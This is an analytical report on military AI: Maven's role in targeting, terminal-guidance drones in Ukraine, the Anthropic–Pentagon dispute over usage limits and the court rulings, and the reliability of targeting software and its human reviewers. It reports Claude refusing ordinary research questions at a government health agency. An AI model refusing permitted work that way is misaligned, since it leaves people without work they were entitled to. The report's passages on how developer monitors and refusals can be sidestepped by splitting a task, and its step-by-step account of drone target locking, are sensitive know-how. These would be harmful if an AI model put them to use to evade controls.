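The Maven Smart System is the best-documented case of AI in combat. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage. Google was the first partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir later built a full command system. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes how it works, relying partly on Palantir's own demonstrations. The software pulls in satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other data from more than 150 sources. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets, while blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike areas. Another tool suggests which aircraft or gun should attack each target, and with what munition.

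Maven is thus a decision-support system, though it covers most of the kill chain. It had just over 20,000 active users in May 2025, according to Today Headline's *Pentagon boosts budget for Palantir’s AI software*. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Mazol put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. The Marine Corps made it available to every command, including the reserves, from October 1. About 5,500 Marines had used it in a single month that summer, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026), and Marines now file their situation reports through it.

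An increase in Maven users doesn't necessarily mean more targeting. Maven has spread into logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budget data, and has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. A clerk who checks ammunition stocks and an officer who picks targets both count as users, and no public figures separate the two.

The evidence of AI use in combat comes from Operation Epic Fury, the American war against Iran in 2026. Terrill reported that officials said they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. Stanley said in September that Maven helped the armed forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. These figures are reasonably consistent, since they imply about 500 targets a day at the start and an average of about 340 over the whole period.

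The war is good evidence that the United States relies on Maven in combat, but it is much less clear whether AI chose the targets. "Identify and bomb" suggests that the software found them, while "helped strike" could mean only that officers looked at the target on Maven's map before approving an attack. Many targets in a campaign like this are fixed sites, such as air bases, which planners probably had on file for years. Officials haven't published how many of the 13,000 targets the image-recognition models found first, or how many of the models' suggestions officers rejected.

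Claims about speed have a similar problem. In May 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then ran part of Maven, described an Army *goal* of making 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. In March 2026 Tom's Hardware reported, from another talk by the same official, that Maven *can* generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. The system may have improved that much in ten months. But a recommendation is also much less than a decision, and an officer who considered each one seriously would have 3.6 seconds for it. A later section covers how well people check such systems' suggestions and what happens when they don't.

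Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered in March 2026 that Maven become a "program of record" by September 30. A program of record has its own line in the Pentagon's long-term budget and is harder to cancel than an experimental system. An army also builds its training and staffing around it.

### The money

For fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30, the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy. This was their first separate budget line, Tom's Hardware reported, using an analysis by MeriTalk. Of the total, $9.4 billion (70%) was for uncrewed aircraft, $1.7 billion was for uncrewed ships and other maritime systems, and only $1.2 billion (about 9%) was for AI software. Most of the money was therefore for drones, and the total doesn't show how much AI they carry. It also leaves out AI that the services buy as part of other systems, such as the software in a missile.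 The request was a little over 1% of a defence budget of about $1 trillion.

Spending on Maven is easy to exaggerate. The Pentagon awarded a $480 million contract in May 2024 and a year later raised the ceiling, the most it may spend, to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. It may well spend less. In July 2025 the Army signed an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion, but this combined 75 existing contracts for many kinds of software. Tom's Hardware reported in a headline that investment in Maven was growing from $480 million to $13 billion, which appears to compare one software contract with the Pentagon's budget line for all its drones and AI tools.

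Computing capacity may limit adoption more than money does. Stanley said that the spread of AI into everything "scares me", because the department lacks the computing capacity to run it. The armed forces can't train a model on secret data in an ordinary commercial data centre. Harper reported that officials were asking Congress in September 2026, just before the 2027 budget year began, to fund AI Arsenal, a programme to build data centres that the government would own and contractors would operate. Until these are built, putting frontier models on every secret network will partly depend on finding the computers to run them.

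### AI-guided drones in Ukraine and Russia

The war in Ukraine involves far simpler AI on far more machines. Ukraine made 2.2 million drones in 2024 and 4.5 million in 2025, according to IMD, which gives no source for either figure. The 2025 figure matches a purchasing target that Ukraine's defence ministry announced in March of that year, so it may be a plan rather than a count. President Vladimir Putin said that Russia made more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. Both governments have a reason to overstate their production.

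Most of these are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. Their main weakness is the radio link. Jammers near the front drown out the signal, and as the drone descends towards its target, hills and buildings block it too. The link therefore tends to fail in the last seconds, when the pilot needs it most. Terminal guidance is software that takes over for this final stretch:

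1. The pilot flies the drone by radio until a target comes into view.
2. The pilot marks the target on the screen, and a small computer on board stores what that patch of the image looks like. This is the lock.
3. In each new video frame, the software searches for the same pattern, measures how far it has moved from the aiming point, and steers to correct the difference.
4. The radio link fails.
5. The drone goes on tracking the pattern until it hits something.

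A basic tracker follows a pattern of pixels and doesn't need a frontier model or any understanding of what a tank is. It can lose the pattern in smoke or under trees, or jump to a similar vehicle nearby. In the Pentagon's terms, a drone that uses one is semi-autonomous because a person picked the target. But once the drone loses its link to the pilot, nobody can call off the attack, even if the pilot then realises that the target is an ambulance.

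IMD reports that "AI-enabled autonomous navigation" raised the success rate of Ukrainian strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Many articles repeat these numbers, usually without giving a source. The same range appears in Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Bondar gave it as a general estimate, not as the result of a trial comparing guided and unguided drones under the same conditions, so it is best treated as a claim. Her report also came out too early in 2025 for the figures to describe what happened as production grew over that year, though IMD's sentence reads that way.

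The low figure may also be too low. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in February 2025 that 60–80% of Ukrainian pilot-guided drones failed to reach their target, so 20–40% did reach it. The high figure could easily reflect who flies the new drones. Expensive equipment tends to go to good crews, and a crew that waits for a clear view before locking on will hit more often with or without software. The hit rate also depends on whether analysts count from take-off or from the moment of lock, because terminal guidance can't help a drone that loses its signal before the pilot has found a target.

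Still, a large improvement is plausible for the attacks that guidance helps. If jamming in the last few hundred metres causes most failures, preventing those failures could double or triple the success rate.

The effect on the whole war depends on how many drones have the software. No reliable public count exists, but the known contracts are small next to total production. The drone software company Auterion announced in July 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of that year, under a Pentagon contract. That would equip about 0.7% of 4.5 million drones. Other companies also supply guidance, so the real share is higher, though probably still a small minority. The German firm Helsing has delivered thousands of AI-equipped attack drones to Ukraine, according to IMD.

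The software's effect on the overall success rate depends on the share of drones that carry it. A rough calculation can assume that 15% of drones succeed without the software and 75% with it. If every drone had gained the software while production doubled, successful strikes would have risen about tenfold, from some 330,000 a year to 3.4 million. Nothing in the course of the war suggests such an increase. If one drone in a hundred carried the software, the average success rate would rise from 15% to only 15.6%. Readers who take IMD's sentence to describe Ukraine's drones in general will be badly misled, even if the 70–80% figure is right for the drones that have the software.

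Both armies also avoid jamming without AI by flying drones that trail an optical fibre back to the pilot, which carries a signal that jammers cannot block. Where fibre works well, there is less reason to pay for guidance software.

What is known about Russia's use of AI comes largely from Ukraine. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service published a breakdown of a Russian attack drone, the V2U, and said that the drone searches for and selects targets by itself, using a small commercial computer made by Nvidia. If so, the V2U counts as an autonomous weapon system, a bigger step than terminal guidance. The circuit boards in the wreckage are strong evidence that the drone carries a capable computer, but it is harder to establish from debris what the software does with it. Ukraine also had an interest in drawing attention to Western chips in Russian weapons.

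Ukraine's forces also use decision support, running Maven and other Palantir tools to combine data from thousands of sensors and choose how to stop incoming drones, according to *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir*, by the Polish outlet Defence24. The article credits Maven with helping Ukraine stop most Russian attack drones despite a shortage of air defences, but doesn't separate Maven's contribution from that of guns, interceptors and crews.

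### China

China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and Chinese military writers have since built a large literature on how AI will change command. The Pentagon's annual reports to Congress on Chinese military power describe a concept called Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, in which the People's Liberation Army would use big data and AI to find weak points in an enemy's network of forces and strike them. Doctrine of this kind shows what an army wants to do. The Pentagon also has some interest in describing a formidable rival, since it uses these reports to argue for its own budget.

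Procurement records are better evidence of what China's military is buying. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University searched about 66,000 published Chinese military purchasing records from 2020 and found 343 contracts related to AI. These included contracts for intelligence analysis, maintenance, uncrewed vehicles and information warfare. The researchers estimated that China was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on military AI. The estimate is now old, and a purchase notice doesn't show whether the product arrived or worked. China also keeps its most sensitive contracts off public sites, so a search like this is more likely to miss missile software than warehouse software.

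Assessments of how far China's armed forces have adopted AI rely heavily on inference. China showed drones and uncrewed vehicles at its 2025 parade, but it is unclear how much they can do without an operator. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so it has no combat record to compare with Ukraine's or America's. Analysts who say that China has caught up, or that it lags years behind, are mostly extrapolating from its strength in commercial AI and drone manufacturing. To use AI, an army also has to collect data, train its staff and trust the results, and outsiders can see very little of that.

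### NATO and Poland

NATO bought Maven for its top military command in March 2025 and declared the system fully technically capable on June 22, 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026), which relays reports by Reuters and others. This is good evidence that NATO has fielded Maven at a headquarters, but its members mostly fight with their own systems, and they disagree about those systems.

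Poland has gone furthest, signing a five-year contract in late 2026 to give Palantir's Maven to every branch of its armed forces. The contract is worth 1.2 billion zloty (about $300 million) and followed three years of tests, talks and exercises, according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*. The Polish defence ministry promises that an authorised person will always make the decision to act and that Palantir will have no access to the data. Clubic's *Alors que l'Europe cherche des alternatives souveraines, la Pologne mise sur Palantir* points out that outsiders cannot verify this because the contract is secret.

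Germany and France have declined Maven for their own forces because they don't want to depend on an American supplier. Denmark has reportedly suspended talks about it, and the Dutch armed forces want a European alternative by 2028. These are objections to the supplier rather than to military AI. France has developed its own service, and Helsing and Thales are selling European command software. Competition might make a shared failure less likely, because a fault in Maven wouldn't affect every ally at once. But competition would also leave allies with several systems that may interpret the same radar data differently.

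### Adoption by country and function

| Country or body | Function | Strongest level of evidence | Main weakness of that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Office work (GenAI.mil) | Fielded | User numbers conflict |
| United States | Decision support (Maven) | Used in combat | Officials don't say what the AI contributed |
| United States | New projects such as Swarm Forge and Agent Network | Announced | Results go to senior officials, not the public |
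| Ukraine | Drones with terminal guidance | Used in combat | Share of drones unknown; success rate is an estimate |
| Ukraine | Decision support for air defence | Used in combat | No separate measure of Maven's effect |
| Russia | Drones that may select targets | Used in combat, by Ukraine's account | Comes from an enemy's study of wreckage |
| China | Intelligence analysis, maintenance, uncrewed vehicles | Contracted | Old and partial records; no combat use to study |
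| NATO command | Decision support (Maven) | Fielded | No public account of how staff use it |
| Poland | Decision support (Maven) | Contracted | Secret contract |

Secrecy distorts these rows in different directions. Governments publicise office tools to make a department look modern, and they announce impressive weapons to deter enemies or please voters. They say much less about systems that failed, and hardly anything about how often targeting tools are wrong. AI in nuclear forces, covered in a later section, is even more secret. News feeds, which IMD's dashboard uses to follow military AI, therefore contain much more about chatbots that write award citations than about software that could start or widen a war. A reading can rise after a burst of announcements when little has changed in the field, and it can stay the same when a dangerous system enters service.

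## What limits have AI companies put on military use?

In January 2026, Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause into the Pentagon's AI contracts, which meant asking some suppliers to give up their own rules. Developers usually put these rules in a usage policy, which lists what customers may do with their models. Several large developers' policies once banned military use altogether. By 2026 they had dropped most of those restrictions, and the main dispute was about two that remained.

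### From bans to contracts

After the 2018 protests over Project Maven, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped the pledge in February 2025. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when it deleted those words but kept a rule against using its models to develop or use weapons. Meta's terms for Llama prohibited military use until November 2024, when the company made an exception for US government agencies and their contractors. xAI, founded in 2023, doesn't seem to have had a general ban on military use.

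Anthropic took on military work fairly early but prohibited some uses. American intelligence and defence agencies have used its Claude models since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The usage policy for this work was looser than the ordinary one, and by January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Officials didn't treat those bans as a security problem at the time, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

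In mid-2025 all of these companies except Meta won the Pentagon contracts, worth up to $200 million each, that IMD later cited.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's two refusals

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. Pentagon officials told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, began exchanging emails and draft contract language.

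Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

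Amodei (2026) refused on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He called Hegseth's two threats contradictory because the first treated Claude as a danger and the second treated it as essential. Claude could be both, since an army can depend on a supplier it doesn't trust, but the first threat would have removed Claude from the Pentagon's systems and the second would have kept it there.

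At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have prevented an airline that flies soldiers from using Claude to answer passengers' emails. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

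The formal designation, which Hegseth signed on March 3, was much narrower. Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The negotiations hadn't quite ended. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### The arguments for each side

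The government mainly argues that a company that adds its own rules takes part in military decisions without answering to the public, whereas voters elect the president, Congress passes laws, and courts enforce them. Firms that sell fighter jets, by comparison, don't choose how the jets are used. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over operations. The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, considers "all lawful use" highly unusual contract language, but even if it is, that doesn't settle who should decide how the military uses AI.

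There is also a practical argument that a commander can't plan around software that might refuse an order in the middle of a battle. In a March 2 memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. If his account is right, Anthropic probably meant this as flexibility, but it would have given the company a say in particular operations, which fits poorly with Amodei's position that companies should stay out of operational decisions.

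Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons is about reliability. Amodei called partly autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and said that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he argued that today's frontier models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets with no person involved, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. As a developer, Anthropic is well placed to know how its own models fail. It offered to work with the Pentagon on improving their reliability, but by Amodei's account the Pentagon did not accept.

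The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires rigorous testing, which could keep unreliable models off the battlefield, but only while that requirement remains in force. The White House has already ordered a review of the directive. An "any lawful use" standard offers little protection where the government can rewrite the rules without Congress.

Anthropic's argument about surveillance is mainly about values. Amodei wrote that under current law the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. Mass surveillance can therefore be lawful. The government's argument seems stronger here than on weapons, because Congress should decide how much privacy citizens have, and a software company has no special expertise in that question. But Amodei also raised a concern about reliability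 when he told Michael that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

### The lawsuits and rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so on March 9 the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26. She wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command. Michael called the decision "a disgrace", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

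The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against interference with the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Both courts later issued full rulings and reached opposite results on largely the same facts.

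| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law used for the designation | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is hostile intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
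| Procedures the Pentagon skipped | Harmful to Anthropic | Harmless |
| Result | Designation permanently blocked | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin found Michael's memo very thin. The government had by then backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude running on military systems, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a model after delivery. To change Claude's behaviour, it has to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. Justice Department lawyers also said, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, that the Section 3252 designation wouldn't stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system, which is hard to reconcile with officials'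 fear of sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied partly on two pieces of evidence. Claude had declined to answer questions from a government agency's researchers, and the company had said that a possible operation would break its terms. The majority also reasoned that Anthropic could influence Claude through training, even with no access afterwards. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought that this law, too, requires malicious intent.

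Neither piece of evidence is very strong. Lin's ruling describes a refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin also discussed an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in an operation, possibly the one the D.C. Circuit meant, and found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company didn't object. The majority's point about training is stronger, since a developer does shape what its model will refuse, and tests can miss deliberately hidden behaviour. But that point applies equally to every company that sells the Pentagon a model.

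On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018, though three cases are a small sample.

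In late November the court had still not decided, so the designation it had upheld remained in force. Contractors do not have to remove Claude from Pentagon work unless a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

Michael said on CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities". The website Freedom Bunker relayed the interview in *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), along with CNBC's report that the Pentagon had used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Michael also complained that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two in the court record, and he may have been describing the policy for ordinary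 customers.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI has disclosed the most about its terms. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

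The wording of OpenAI's contract is weaker than the red lines. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". But American policy doesn't require a human in the loop. If no rule requires human control over a particular weapon, this clause doesn't ban the model from directing it.

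OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limits by changing its rules. In the wording OpenAI published, the testing requirement cites the 2023 directive by date, but the clause on human control refers to policy in general. The rest of the contract may clarify whether later policy changes would affect that clause.

On March 2, after the first announcement, OpenAI and the Pentagon strengthened the protection against surveillance by adding a ban on deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans. The ban includes the use of personal data bought from companies, which was Amodei's main example. They also agreed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate contract. The ban covers "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so it may not cover an analyst who is looking for a foreign spy and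 ends up with files on thousands of Americans.

In July OpenAI restated the three limits in a set of national security principles, and it now supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Much less is public about xAI and Google. IMD reported that xAI agreed to put Grok on classified networks with no usage restrictions, but gave no source and quoted no contract. Google has probably accepted the Pentagon's clause allowing all lawful uses, perhaps with additions like OpenAI's. Its Gemini model is on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic that joining that platform meant accepting all lawful uses, and Hegseth's July deadline for the clause has passed.

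### How a company can enforce a limit

Contractual limits mainly restrain people who intend to obey them. A Pentagon lawyer who reads a ban on autonomous weapons will probably advise against a project that breaks it. If officials break the ban anyway, the company can end the contract or sue, but only if it finds out. Anthropic had almost no way to detect violations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon as "a purely contractual limit". Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the scoring system can't block anything.

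Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests. Trained refusals work on a classified network even when nobody from the company is watching, but the model can judge a request only from the information it has. It may refuse to choose a target and fire, but if a program asks it to rank 20 vehicles by military value, it will probably comply, because it can't tell whether the list will go to an officer or a missile. Refusals can also block legitimate work, as the disease researchers found. Since September they have also carried a legal risk, because the D.C. Circuit accepted Claude's refusals as evidence for the designation.

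Cloud-only access keeps the model in a data centre, where the company can monitor it. OpenAI runs classifiers, separate programs that check for forbidden uses, and can update them. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, which its contract doesn't allow. This argument is good when applied to a drone that must keep working when the enemy jams its radio, but weaker where communications work, since a model in a data centre could choose targets for a hundred drones at once with nobody approving them. Cloud-only access does even less to prevent mass surveillance, because analysts can search databases from a data centre.

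OpenAI also has engineers and safety researchers with security clearances. They can ask what a project is for, which a classifier can't do. But a small team can't follow every user, and the customer controls much of what the team sees. Secrecy law prevents team members from telling the public about a breach, though they could tell cleared colleagues or the department's inspectors.

OpenAI's written limits are therefore weaker than Anthropic's but easier to enforce. OpenAI also has more of the control that Michael feared Anthropic had, since it runs and updates software that stands between the Pentagon and the model. The Pentagon accepted this control from OpenAI but designated Anthropic a risk over powers it turned out not to have, so technical control doesn't explain why officials treated the two companies so differently. Perhaps they trusted OpenAI to stay within "all lawful purposes".

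### Company commitments in risk assessments

An assessment that counts company commitments as safeguards has to establish what those commitments prevent. When IMD moved its clock in March, it described the Pentagon's ultimatum as a demand to remove "all safety guardrails", but the demand was about usage restrictions, most of which Anthropic had already agreed to drop. If Anthropic had dropped the last two as well, the Claude Gov models already on the Pentagon's network would have worked as before. The danger would have grown only if officials had then used Claude in ways the contract had kept them from trying.

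Commitments are also weaker as a group than they look one by one, because the Pentagon needs only one willing supplier. Suppose each of four companies has an 80% chance of keeping its ban on autonomous weapons under pressure. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all four keep their bans is 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). In practice, the decisions influence each other. A company that sees a competitor lose government business for refusing may give in sooner, though the competitor's refusal may also make it easier for the company to refuse.

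Public commitments still have some value. Without Anthropic's refusal, outsiders would know far less about what the Pentagon wanted and what its contracts allow. OpenAI might not have published any of its contract wording, or tightened the surveillance terms three days after signing.

However, refusing has become more expensive. The D.C. Circuit's reading of the law could let agencies exclude any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with their needs, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Anthropic told the California court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, yet it went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A start-up that gets most of its income from the Pentagon could hardly afford to refuse.

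## How reliable are AI targeting systems and the people who check them?

A ban on fully autonomous weapons, like the one Anthropic insisted on, requires a person to approve a strike that software recommends. The protection this gives depends on how often the software is wrong and whether the person has the time and information to notice.

### From sensor to strike

With a system like Maven, targeting takes roughly seven steps, and errors can enter at each of them.

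1. Satellites, drones, radars and listening posts collect data. Clouds can hide a target, a decoy can imitate one, and a photograph may be years old by the time anyone uses it.
2. Detection software marks objects in the data, such as missile launchers. It can miss a real launcher or mark a lorry.
3. Fusion software combines these detections with other reports and with existing databases. Two reports may look like independent confirmation when both come from the same mistaken source.
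4. The system ranks possible targets and suggests a weapon for each. A wrong entry can rank high because a headquarters at that address, if there were one, would be valuable.
5. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders review the list. They may repeat the software's mistake if they see only the data that caused it.
6. A crew launches the weapon. It may miss, or civilians may have arrived since the review.
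7. Analysts assess the damage. Images show whether the building is gone but not whether it was the right building, so a mistaken strike can go into the records as a success.

An error in damage assessment, the last step, can feed back into the first steps. In the Iran war, Maven and Claude together could process damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

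The few public accuracy figures cover only detection. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Newer models probably do better. The figures also don't separate missed targets from false ones, which is the most important distinction for civilians.

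### Why most flags can be wrong

False positives are a particular problem when real targets are rare. Suppose an army searches a population of 1,000,000 people, of whom 10,000 are fighters, using software that flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The software would flag 9,000 fighters and 49,500 civilians, so only about 15% of the people it flagged would be fighters. Even a 5% error rate produces this many false positives because there are 99 civilians for every fighter.

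In general, if *p* is the share of people who are real targets, *d* the share of real targets that the software flags, and *f* the share of other people it wrongly flags, then:

**Share of flags that are right = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)**

| Share of civilians wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
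| 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

An army can reduce false flags by setting a stricter threshold, but the software will then miss more fighters too, which the table ignores.

Human review could remove the false flags, but careful review is slow. With a 5% error rate, reviewers would have 58,500 names to check. At 20 seconds each, about 41 people could finish in one eight-hour day. At half an hour each, the same people would need about 89 working days. Even if they rejected 80% of the false flags and approved every real fighter, 9,900 civilians would stay on the list and make up more than half of it.

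When targets come from a list of known military sites, most recommendations are right because most entries are military. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of correct recommendations may stop looking for mistakes.

### Experiments on the people who check

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying military aircraft. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the best informed.

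In May 2025 the same researchers and a colleague ran the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 members of the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as an AI or a human analyst, then usually gave an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and the participant could change their answer.

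The researchers estimate that when the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. The paper also gives lower rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, but these appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, which is sensible.

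Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. But they counted everyone who didn't change their answer as rejecting the advice, including, judging by the number of trials, people whose answer was already right. The figure is therefore poor evidence that soldiers distrust AI.

The result for wrong advice is encouraging, but it doesn't show that West Point's training made the difference, because the academy selects its students and the researchers surveyed the public in 2022, three years before the cadets. The stakes were also much lower than in a real decision to kill someone, since the cadets were looking at pictures for a little course credit.

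The experiment measured only errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice. It couldn't measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when an officer assumes that the software would have flagged an outdated record.

Research outside the military gives some reason for optimism about human checkers. The review *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. The evidence was much weaker when professionals did tasks from their own jobs. But Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If so, making the software more consistently accurate would partly weaken the human check on it.

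### Israel's systems in Gaza

Israel's army has used at least two AI systems to help choose targets in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other sites, while Lavender rates people by how likely they are to be militants. The army has confirmed that it uses Gospel, and said in November 2023 that the system used automatic tools to produce targets quickly.

The most serious claims about Lavender come from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli magazine *+972*, which relied on six anonymous intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each one, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also alleged that the army went ahead knowing that about 10% of the flags were wrong, and that it accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

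The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify each target. The disagreement is partly about wording, since a database that ranks people by how likely they are to be militants does much the same job as a system that recommends targets. But the two sides also disagree about what the analysts did, and outsiders can't settle that without the army's records.

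In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues call the claim that reviews lasted seconds "likely incorrect", citing later *Washington Post* reporting. They attribute the results to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. If so, responsibility would shift from hurried analysts to the people who set the threshold, but the flags would be no more accurate.

Even the alleged 10% error rate would be impressive for a search through a whole population. In the hypothetical example above, the software would have to wrongly flag only about one civilian in a thousand to match it. But 10% of 37,000 is 3,700 people. The army decides separately how many civilian deaths to accept for each target, and that decision could cause more harm than the software's mistakes.

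### The campaign against Iran

US officials have confirmed that AI had a general role in the 2026 war. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, said in March that AI tools let his staff sift through huge amounts of data in seconds. Klare reported that Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said commanders could go from identifying a target to ordering the strike without leaving Maven.

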